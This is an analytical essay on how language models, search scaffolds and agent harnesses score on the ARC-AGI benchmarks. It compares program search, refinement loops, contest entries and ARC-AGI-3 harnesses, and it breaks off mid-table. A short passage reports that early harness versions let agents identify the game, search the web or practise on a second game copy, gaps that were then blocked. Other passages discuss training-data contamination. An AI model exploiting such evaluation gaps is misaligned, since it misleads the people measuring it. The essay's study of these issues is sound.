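This program passes both examples, but so does one that always puts red in the second-to-last cell, because blue happens to be at the end of both rows. On the test input, the loop gives 0 0 0 2 1 0 0, while the fixed-position program gives 0 0 0 0 1 2 0. Scaffolds therefore collect many programs and take a vote on their outputs. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) weights each program's vote by the share of examples it gets right. If a third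 program finds the blue cell and places red to its left, it gives the same answer as the loop, so that answer gets two points. The fixed-position program's answer gets one point, and the original program's answer gets half a point. ARC's current rules allow two answers per test grid, so the scaffold submits the top two.

Someone or something still has to think of the right program, and the record on ARC mostly concerns how to do that.

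### From blind search to language models

Program search on ARC is older than useful language models. Entrants to the 2020 contest wrote small programming languages made of grid operations, such as rotating and recolouring, and had a computer try enormous numbers of combinations. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that this brute-force approach dominated the contest and that, four years later, programs written with the help of language models still didn't clearly beat brute force. Both approaches scored in the 40% range on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, with similar amounts of computing.

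Brute-force search fails when its language lacks an operation that the puzzle needs. *Structural Grid Descriptors Predict Within-Task Solver Success on ARC-AGI* (2026) compared two symbolic solvers on 400 puzzles. Both failed on 229, which is consistent with gaps in the language. Half-finished grids helped predict which runs would fail, but giving those runs' remaining time to others worked no better than redistributing it at random.

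A language model can write in Python, which has no such gaps, and it tends to suggest plausible programs first. In 2024, Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved about 50% of the public puzzles, a record at the time. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists it as program synthesis with extensive sampling.

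Jeremy Berman used evolutionary search, which keeps the best programs and produces variants of them. His system generated candidate functions, ranked them by their results on the examples, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write improved versions of the best ones. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports a score of 53.6%, when the best language models alone scored 18%. The search therefore added at least 35 points to Sonnet's score by itself. But the rules allowed up to $10,000 in model fees for 500 puzzles, or $20 each, which is enough to generate many answers per puzzle.

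On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, which produced its answer grids directly, without a Python interpreter for testing programs. It solved 75.7% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Both scores are well above Berman's. Reasoning in writing had overtaken program search on ARC-AGI-1, though the higher score still depended on heavy computation for each puzzle.

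### Evolving instructions in English

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. It keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but has harder rules. Its designers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026).

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman argues that many ARC-AGI-2 rules depend on context and on recognizing patterns, so Python code for them becomes long and brittle. He kept the evolutionary search but had it evolve plain English instructions instead of Python. To test a set of instructions, the scaffold uses another model call to apply them to the example inputs, then compares the results with the correct outputs. With xAI's Grok 4, this system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

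A model can describe in English a rule it could not easily code, but English instructions lack many of the advantages of programs. A model has to carry them out, so the iteration goes back inside the model. Checking the output is also less informative than with a Python function, which does the same thing every time. A wrong output may mean that the instructions are wrong or that the model followed good instructions badly.

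E. Pang's search stayed with Python and scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. It built a library of reusable functions so later programs could start from larger pieces. Pang's scores are only two or three points below Berman's, which suggests Python was less of an obstacle than Berman thought.

### Training a model on its own searches

In those systems, the model stays the same however long the search runs. Pourcel and colleagues built SOAR, which also trains the model on what the search finds.

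For each puzzle, SOAR generates 3,000 new programs and 3,000 revisions. It chooses which program to revise much as Monte Carlo tree search chooses a branch, using accuracy on the examples as the score. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, SOAR's open models solved 1–2% with one program and 14–26% with search. Their results with search were roughly comparable to those of much stronger models with one program, as GPT-4.1 solved 8% and Claude 4 Sonnet 20.75% without search.

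Pourcel and colleagues then turned the failures into training data. A wrong program is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, one whose outputs are the grids the program produced. In the small example above, the program that moves red two places fails because it turns the second input into 0 0 2 0 0 1, but it would be correct if that grid were the expected output. They fine-tuned the models on these new puzzles paired with their programs, and on revisions that had worked, then searched again with the improved models.

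Four rounds of this solved an extra 10–19% of the puzzles. Continuing the process on the evaluation puzzles, using their examples but not their answers, solved another 3–5%. The final score was 52%. Search with an unchanged model never scored above 26%, so about half of the result came from training.

SOAR's approach has not transferred easily to the harder puzzles. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work that included extending it to ARC-AGI-2. The best result was 1.67%, equivalent to two puzzles out of 120.

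### Poetiq's loop and the models that caught up with it

The company Poetiq had much more success on ARC-AGI-2 by building a loop around the leading commercial models. A model writes code for a puzzle, and the system runs and checks the code and has the model fix any errors. The system then combines the results of several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

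Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of the puzzles at a cost of $0.81 each. Poetiq's loop raised this to 54% at about $31 each, and ARC Prize verified these results. Poetiq reported a similar score for the loop with Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 37.6% alone, so the loop evidently didn't depend on anything specific to Gemini.

The 23-point gain cost 38 times as much money, however. Poetiq's result shows that spending more on a loop can greatly improve the score, but not that revising programs is a better use of the money than writing new ones. A fairer test would spend $31 per puzzle on separate attempts by Gemini, run each resulting program on the examples, and take a vote. A similar comparison on the Game of 24 removed most of tree search's apparent advantage.

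Within the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost matched Poetiq's score without a refinement loop. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, for $1.90 a puzzle. That was just over one puzzle fewer than Poetiq solved, at about a sixteenth of the cost.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
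| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |

The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also show that ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and several others all score 98.5% on it.

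These models may be doing something like Poetiq's loop within their chains of thought. ARC Prize quotes Claude Opus 4.5 writing that its solution "might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints" and that it would look for alternatives. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning, while Google's more expensive Deep Think mode wrote 138,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that developers would eventually build general versions of these loops into the systems they sell. The scores since then fit that prediction, but better training could also have produced them by improving the models' first guesses.

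### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with the same limits for everyone. Entries run without internet access, so entrants can't use GPT, Claude or any other model available only through a company's servers. Winners must publish their code. The final ranking depends on a set of private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

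The 2025 winner, NVARC, was a team of two NVIDIA researchers. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic puzzles, then trained it again on each test puzzle's examples. The model wrote out the answer grid directly instead of searching over programs. It scored 24.03% at about $0.20 a puzzle.

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, had won with 91.25%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs finished second and that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from an offline run on hidden puzzles.

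Neither article explains Chen's method. Faisal credits the year's results in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could mean program search, further training on each puzzle's examples, or both. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), competitive solvers now tend to combine synthetic data, further training, search and several models, so the score alone doesn't show how much search contributed. The only way to find out is to remove the search from Chen's published code and rerun it.

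Another 2026 entry does separate the model from the procedure around it. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes 189 runs on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, which set the public standings during the contest. Each entry gets four modest graphics cards for twelve hours to answer about 340 test grids. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, this allows about 62,000 tokens per grid, enough for one long attempt but not two.

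The model's score under these limits rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. Nguyen and Trinh had fine-tuned it on 1,036 of its own correct chains of thought, but most of the gain came from a new procedure with three parts:

- The software that runs the model enforces a limit on the length of each chain.
- After each answer, the model writes a Python program for the rule, and the system checks it on the examples.
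- Every test grid gets one long attempt before any grid gets a second.

The scaffold's 17-point gain mostly recovered accuracy lost to the time limit, since ARC Prize had measured the same model at 42.36% with no time limit and none of these changes. The program check was still useful because a program that passed the examples gave a second answer that was usually right, whereas answers the model was forced to give at its token limit rarely were.

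Switching to a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, helped more. It has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, so it runs fast. Nguyen and Trinh deleted some of its less useful parts to free memory and gave it a tool for checking programs. It scored 56.67%, their best result.

Better open models probably explain much of the contest's progress since 2025, because entrants could now start from a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 42% unaided. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since Chen scored more than twice that 42%, and 34 points above Nguyen and Trinh's best. Small models also improved. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, compared with 8% for the Tiny Recursive Model a year earlier.

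### Search with no neural network

Removing the neural network is one way to estimate what search contributes. Case and Danger did this with AlexNot, which builds programs from hand-written parts. It favors short programs that leave few errors to correct, because these describe the examples most compactly. An evolutionary search modifies the best candidates, guided by pattern-matching routines for basic ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting, and whether two things are the same.

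AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of CPU time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved more than twice as many on a different set, at about 23,000 times the price. AlexNot's result is impressive for search because the benchmark's designers had removed the puzzles that brute force could solve.

It measures more than search, though, since people supplied the parts and the pattern-matching routines. Search with less help does worse. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) usually starts its evolutionary search from programs written by a language model. When control runs on the public set started from random programs instead, the search never found a program that fitted all of a puzzle's examples. The comparison is only rough because the set-up changed during development, but it fits the view that the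 search depends heavily on good starting guesses.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's model and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone, which may be true, but this score is weak evidence for it. Nguyen and Trinh ran a later release of NVARC's model without AlexNot, and it averaged 28.96%. Repeated runs of identical set-ups had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the 2.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

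### ARC data in training

Models may also score well because they have trained on ARC puzzles. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct ARC colours for the numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) take this as strong evidence that the model had learned from a lot of ARC data.

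A model can recognize the format of ARC puzzles without knowing the answers. Chollet and colleagues worry that the public and hidden puzzles are so similar that a model can prepare for the hidden ones by training on the public ones. They believe this has raised scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but can't tell by how much or whether developers did it on purpose.

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments give a rough idea of the size of the effect for one small model. Further training on 1,920 real ARC-style tasks raised the average score of NVARC's model from 28.96% to 31.72%. Training it on synthetic puzzles instead didn't help, even with almost 96,000 of them, all strictly checked to ensure that their examples identified the rule. The real puzzles seem to provide something beyond practice at inferring rules. NVARC's model had already trained on a lot of ARC-like material, and the first exposure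 to such material could raise the score much more.

How far a score can be trusted therefore depends on which puzzles it comes from. Greenblatt's 50%, SOAR's 52% and AlexNot's 13.33% all come from public sets, whose puzzles and answers are on the internet, although AlexNot has no trained weights that could store answers. Commercial models are tested on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize has to send to the developers' servers, creating some risk of a leak. Chen's 91.25% comes from the private set, which has never been released outside the contest. It is the best evidence that a system can solve nearly all puzzles of this kind without having seen them, though the system may well have trained on similar public puzzles.

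Familiarity with ARC could help most where the examples allow more than one reasonable answer. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says the designers acknowledged some deliberate ambiguity. It also calculates that human participants solved at most about 53% of the semi-private puzzles on average. The human score of 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard means only that at least two people had solved each puzzle, at least in part. The post suggests that ambiguity might explain some human failures, and it predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%, but GPT-6.2 has now scored 95.8%. Either few of the puzzles are truly ambiguous, or the best models have learned which answers ARC's designers prefer.

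### Unequal budgets

Differences in spending make many of these scores hard to compare. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a contest entry could use about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. Other systems qualified for the leaderboard if a full run cost less than $10,000, or about $83 a puzzle, which is 200 times the contest limit. NVARC's 24% and Poetiq's 54% appeared within about a month of each other, but Poetiq spent roughly 150 times as much on each puzzle.

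Chen's result is remarkable partly because the contest allowed so little computing. But the limit covers only the hours in which an entry solves the test puzzles, not the training of its models beforehand, so the system as a whole may still have needed a lot of computing.

### Does the model need to know the answer already?

In its review of 2025, ARC Prize argued that refinement loops work only if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the kind of task. It concluded that AI systems could reliably automate a task if they had this knowledge and a signal of whether an answer was right.

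As a general claim, this is hard to test, because whenever a loop fails, one can say that the model lacked the relevant knowledge, and ARC Prize offers no separate way to measure that knowledge. The claim is also a little odd for ARC, whose puzzles are designed to require only ideas that children acquire before about the age of four. A model that can explain topology presumably knows what it means for one shape to touch another. It may lack experience in combining such ideas into the kinds of rules that ARC uses, but that experience is closer to a skill than to knowledge of a fact.

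A loop can select and repair only what the model proposes, so if every proposal is far from a correct program, the loop will fail even with an accurate checker. This fits SOAR's results, where 6,000 programs per puzzle left an unchanged model at 26% or below and training then raised the limit. It also fits the contrast between two efforts on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis reached 1.67% after three months of Python search, while Poetiq's loop started with a model that could already solve almost a third of the puzzles.

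## One model under different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static grid puzzles with short games and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. The leading models scored below 1% at launch, and by September a model had scored 99.9%. Better models account for much of that rise, but a single model's score can also change greatly with its harness, the program that runs it through the benchmark and controls what it can see, remember and use.

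### Games without instructions

Each game is played on a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. In tu93, the player must get through a maze while disarming turrets. In g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player must plan routes that let the ghosts hold switches open.

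According to ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first level of a game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half of them semi-private and half for the annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics differ.

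### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is h and the player takes a actions, the level earns

min((h/a)², 1.15).

With a baseline of 10 actions, a player who takes 20 earns 25% and one who takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A cap prevents a player from making up for unfinished levels by using fewer actions on the others.

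A player that can solve the games can therefore still score low because it is slow. One that finished every level in three times the baseline would score 11%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In a forum post, momom2 objects that squaring the ratio punishes slower players for no good reason and makes the score most informative near human level.

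Official runs stop when a model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The model then also loses every later level, and those are worth more. According to the launch paper, the cutoff should make little difference because a level finished that late would earn only 4%, but this reasoning leaves out the later levels. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a run in which the agent took 1,008 actions to finish the first level of a game. The baseline was 61, so an official run would have ended after 305 actions with a score of zero.

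Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can reason, run code or try out moves in its own simulator without using any of these actions, so a harness can raise the score by using more computation to reduce the number of actions.

### What the standard harness forgets

The official test at first used a single harness, now called the standard harness. It sends the model the current grid and a prompt containing little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model gets no tools, and its visible reply carries over to the next turn. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% with this harness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%.

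The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. It also reports that the models often recognized what an action did but failed to work out the general rule behind it, and that they mistook the games for familiar ones.

OpenAI looked for the cause in the harness. A reasoning model does most of its thinking in text that the user doesn't see, and the harness deleted this text after every action, so the model kept only its past moves and the brief notes beside them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest messages. That limit leaves room for about 42 grids, since each grid has 4,096 cells.

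This is a severe handicap because the text is in effect the only state a transformer carries forward, so it has to reconstruct the game from its notes before every move.

OpenAI therefore ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. The first keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each setting alone. It also had an obvious interest in showing that the benchmark understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with a newer model on the hidden games.

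### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC Prize now reports results from a second official harness, the provider adapter, which lets a model use its developer's own context management. For OpenAI's models, this means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

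| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The adapter gave better results at every setting. It also cost less each time, unlike Poetiq's loop on ARC-AGI-2, so extra computation can't explain the gain. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

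Effort matters much less when the model keeps its earlier reasoning. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points under the standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation. More effort helps the model work the game out again before each move, which it only has to do if it has lost its earlier reasoning.

Under the standard harness, Astra strangely scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model that can't reason privately may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, saving private reasoning can't explain the 61 points that the adapter added with no reasoning effort, and compaction probably mattered more.

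News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the official leaderboard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement in about two months.

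The adapter only stops the harness from discarding the model's intermediate reasoning. It contains no search procedure, and ARC Prize mentions no tools. Astra still had to explore, find the rules and plan, and at maximum effort it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Nobody outside OpenAI can see how it did this, but its visible notes from the games include ordered plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in a shorthand it invented for them.

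### Search programs that the model writes during play

Other harnesses let the model write code. Most build on coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which run a model in a loop with access to files, a command line and usually Python. Fox and colleagues' PRO-LONG adds only a log file to such an agent. The file records every action, the model's plan at the time and the resulting grid. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long and contains no instruction to build a simulator or run a search.

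The models wrote them anyway. In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a function that predicts both blocks' positions after each move, then used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 moves. If the maze has 100 free squares, the two blocks can be in at most 10,000 pairs of positions. A program can check all of these almost instantly, whereas listing every possible sequence of 50 moves would be infeasible. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on this game in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% for the same agent without the log.

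ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it built a set of tools for each game. In tu93 it started with `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` for the guards and `patrol_solver.py` for the moving patrols. It used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

Unlike in tree of thoughts, the model itself writes the search program, which then runs without calling the model. Katz and colleagues used GPT-4 in much the same way on the Game of 24, but the rules of that game are public knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover the rules first, and once it has an accurate simulator, the search is routine.

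A simulator can also be wrong, but the model can check it against the log. In the game s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed all its recorded actions through its simulator and compared the predicted grids with the real ones. The model then revised a rule that didn't fit. The log serves as a verifier, like the example pairs in the static puzzles, and a wrong rule can pass either check.

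### Memory and computation separately

Fox and colleagues tested how much of PRO-LONG's score depends on the log and how much on the tools, using GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games with at most 500 actions per game.

| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, but only a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| The log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
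| The log and all the tools | 41.2% |

Complete memory with almost no computation did about as well as full computation without the log, and the two together did much better than either. Python's 11 points could come from running code to find things in the log, running code to plan, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these uses.

The log also made a long context unnecessary. When Fox and colleagues cut the model's context window from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the score with the log was 44.3%, slightly higher than before but within the margin of error. The score without the log fell. Deleting the agent's other files after every call, including any notes or programs it had saved, lowered the score by about four points without the log and hardly changed it with the log. These results fit the theory that transformers struggle to find their place in a long text.

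GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% under the standard harness, but on harder games, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Still, an ordinary coding agent with no log and no special design seems to have closed a good part of it.

### Procedures designed by people

Some harnesses include instructions for how to approach the task. In Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes a function that predicts the next grid from a grid and an action. It tests this function against the recorded history with a dedicated tool, then uses breadth-first search to find a plan. GPT-5.5 took much the same steps unprompted in m0r0, but in Schema people chose them in advance.

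Fox and colleagues rescored Schema's published runs with a limit of 500 actions per game. Schema reached 84.4%, against 82.1% for PRO-LONG, with both scores taken from the better of two runs. PRO-LONG came this close with less than a quarter as many tokens, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to require Schema's prescribed procedure.

Rodionov tested this more directly with four versions of one Codex agent. The simplest had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a simulator and planning code. In the third, the controller also repeatedly prompted the model to simplify its rules. The fourth added fixed templates and programs that replayed the recorded actions and reported any mismatch. All four could run Python at any time.

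| Model and effort | Description only | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with replay checks scored highest every time, but with GPT-5.5 at its higher setting, it beat the simplest version by only 2.3 points and used more than three times as many tokens. Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at that setting added 32 points to the simplest version's score. Requiring a simulator, with no other help, lowered the score in three of the four cases. A model may do better if it can choose when to write a simulator than if it must maintain one throughout.

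Rodionov ran each version only once per game, so small differences in this table mean little. With GPT-5.5, the checked version scored 85.93% on one game at the lower effort setting and 4.76% on the same game at extra-high effort.

Rodionov then ran updated versions of the first and last agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with OpenAI's test, these runs give results for one model in four setups on the same public games, all at maximum effort.

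| GPT-5.6 Sol's harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex agent with Python and a written description | 96.0% |
| The same, with a required simulator, simplification and replay checks | 98.8% |

The largest gain came from moving to a coding agent, and the smallest came from the procedure added on top of it. But the coding agents had advantages besides Python. Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level, and the controller prompted the model to rethink its approach when it got stuck. So the table can't show how much of the 58-point jump is due to code.

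Astra's results suggest that a strong enough model doesn't need the harness. With the provider adapter, Astra scored 98.6% on harder games at the same effort setting. Earlier results on ARC-AGI-2 had similarly suggested that stronger models could do without Poetiq's loop.

### Nvidia's 100%

NVIDIA first used the agent system AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to speed up code for its own chips. AVO saves the agent's results and reasoning beyond a single context, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5 in AVO finished all 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 100%. NVIDIA credits AVO with raising Opus 5 from "a 30% model baseline".

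That baseline comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports 30.16% at high effort. Official scores never come from the public games. The two figures therefore differ in the games and the reasoning setting as well as the harness, and Nvidia says the figures don't measure AVO's contribution.

A better comparison is with VISTA, another harness, which had already finished the same 183 levels with Opus 5 running in Claude Code. AVO needed 6,624 actions, 12% fewer than VISTA's 7,542, and even this gap could come from other differences between the two systems. Nvidia chose not to centre AVO on writing a simulator, so a 100% score doesn't require one.

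Much simpler setups scored nearly as high. *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (Kai, 2026) mentions a project called arc-code that reached 96.2% on the public games with plain Claude Code. The Strands Agents team, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for a harness that borrows PRO-LONG's log.

The main harnesses differ in these ways:

| Harness | Memory between moves | Outside computation | Procedure designed by people |
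|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes the model chooses to keep | None | None |
| Provider adapter | Private reasoning, and summaries of older text | None | None |
| PRO-LONG | A complete log | Python and text search | Almost none |
| AVO | Saved results and reasoning | Coding tools | A supervisor steps in when the agent is stuck |
| Schema | A simulator that the model keeps updating | Tools for testing and running the simulator | Write a simulator, test it, search it |

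Memory and code don't guarantee a good result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OpenClaw, a general agent with both, at 5.2%. DreamTeam, which divides the work among six fixed roles, scored 38.1% and cost $18,000. A later entry by Rodionov scored 99.0% for $400. These entries used different models, so their scores can't be used to rank the harnesses.

### Public games and the better of two runs

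Nearly all the scores for harnesses with code come from the 25 public games. Anyone can play these, so a designer can adjust a harness until it works on them, and models released since March may have been trained on them. A carelessly built harness can also leak information. Early versions of Rodionov's harness let an agent identify the game, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practise on without using up actions. Rodionov blocked all three and excluded the affected results.

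Hidden games prevent most of this, but developers can still train on similar games, as they can with the static puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be specific to ARC's format.

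Some headline scores also count only the better of two runs on each game. Suppose a model plays a game perfectly half the time and otherwise scores nothing. Its average is 50%, but the better of two runs averages 75%. For GPT-5.5 in PRO-LONG, single runs averaged 41.2% and the best of five averaged 60.1%, with no change to the model or the harness. Choosing the better run requires knowing the scores, which a player meeting a new game wouldn't know.

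Schema's announcement, which westurner quotes in a forum post, reports a score of 99% with "Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5". According to Fox and colleagues, that figure takes the better of up to two attempts across the two models, with up to 3,000 actions per game, so it doesn't show how well either model does in Schema. PRO-LONG with Fable 5 averaged 94.6% over single runs with 2,000 actions, and 97.4% after a second run of some games.

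### Which harness is the fair test

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, so differences in score come from the models. The harness supplies everything needed to solve a game, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with that. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad either. The provider adapter makes comparisons between companies harder, because each score reflects both a model and its developer's software for managing context. Outsiders also can't inspect the reasoning the adapter preserves.

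The case for the adapter is that it tests models as people use them. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so deleting it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. Retaining reasoning also gives the model no advice about ARC's games, unlike a harness with instructions to write a simulator.

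The standard harness is a reasonable test of how well a model can summarize what it knows in notes. The adapter is a better test of whether a model can iterate and search without an outside program to direct it, because it leaves all the decisions to the model and doesn't interrupt its chain of thought. A low score under the standard harness could mean either that the model can't search or that it keeps forgetting what it has found.

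The launch paper warns that people can build their own knowledge of the games into a harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Even momom2, who compares refusing harnesses to refusing chain of thought, would presumably not count that score as a result for the model.

The paper also argues that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With an early harness by Fox and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, where it had scored 0% with no harness. On the game BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

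But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers could see, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Fox and colleagues' later version also helped outside ARC, on the dungeon game NetHack. When GPT-5.6 could keep its log over five attempts, its best progress score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log.

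Later results on BP35 suggest the model was the main obstacle. Rodionov's four agents scored between 0.07% and 24.67% with GPT-5.4. The updated version with replay checks scored 100% with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort.

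## Is the gain capability or elicitation?

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when its harness stopped discarding its reasoning, with no change to its weights. Whether this is a new capability or better elicitation of an existing one depends on the meaning of "capability", a word people use in at least three ways.

The answer depends on what "capability" means. It can mean what the weights do in one pass. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems in one pass and 91% when it had room to write, so under this definition the room to write gave it new abilities. Capability can also mean what the model does when it has room to write. Under this definition, Opus 4.5 had the ability all along, and requiring an immediate answer hid it. Or capability can mean what a whole system does, including any tools, verifier and search program around the model.

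| Gain | If capability means one pass | If it means the model with room to write |
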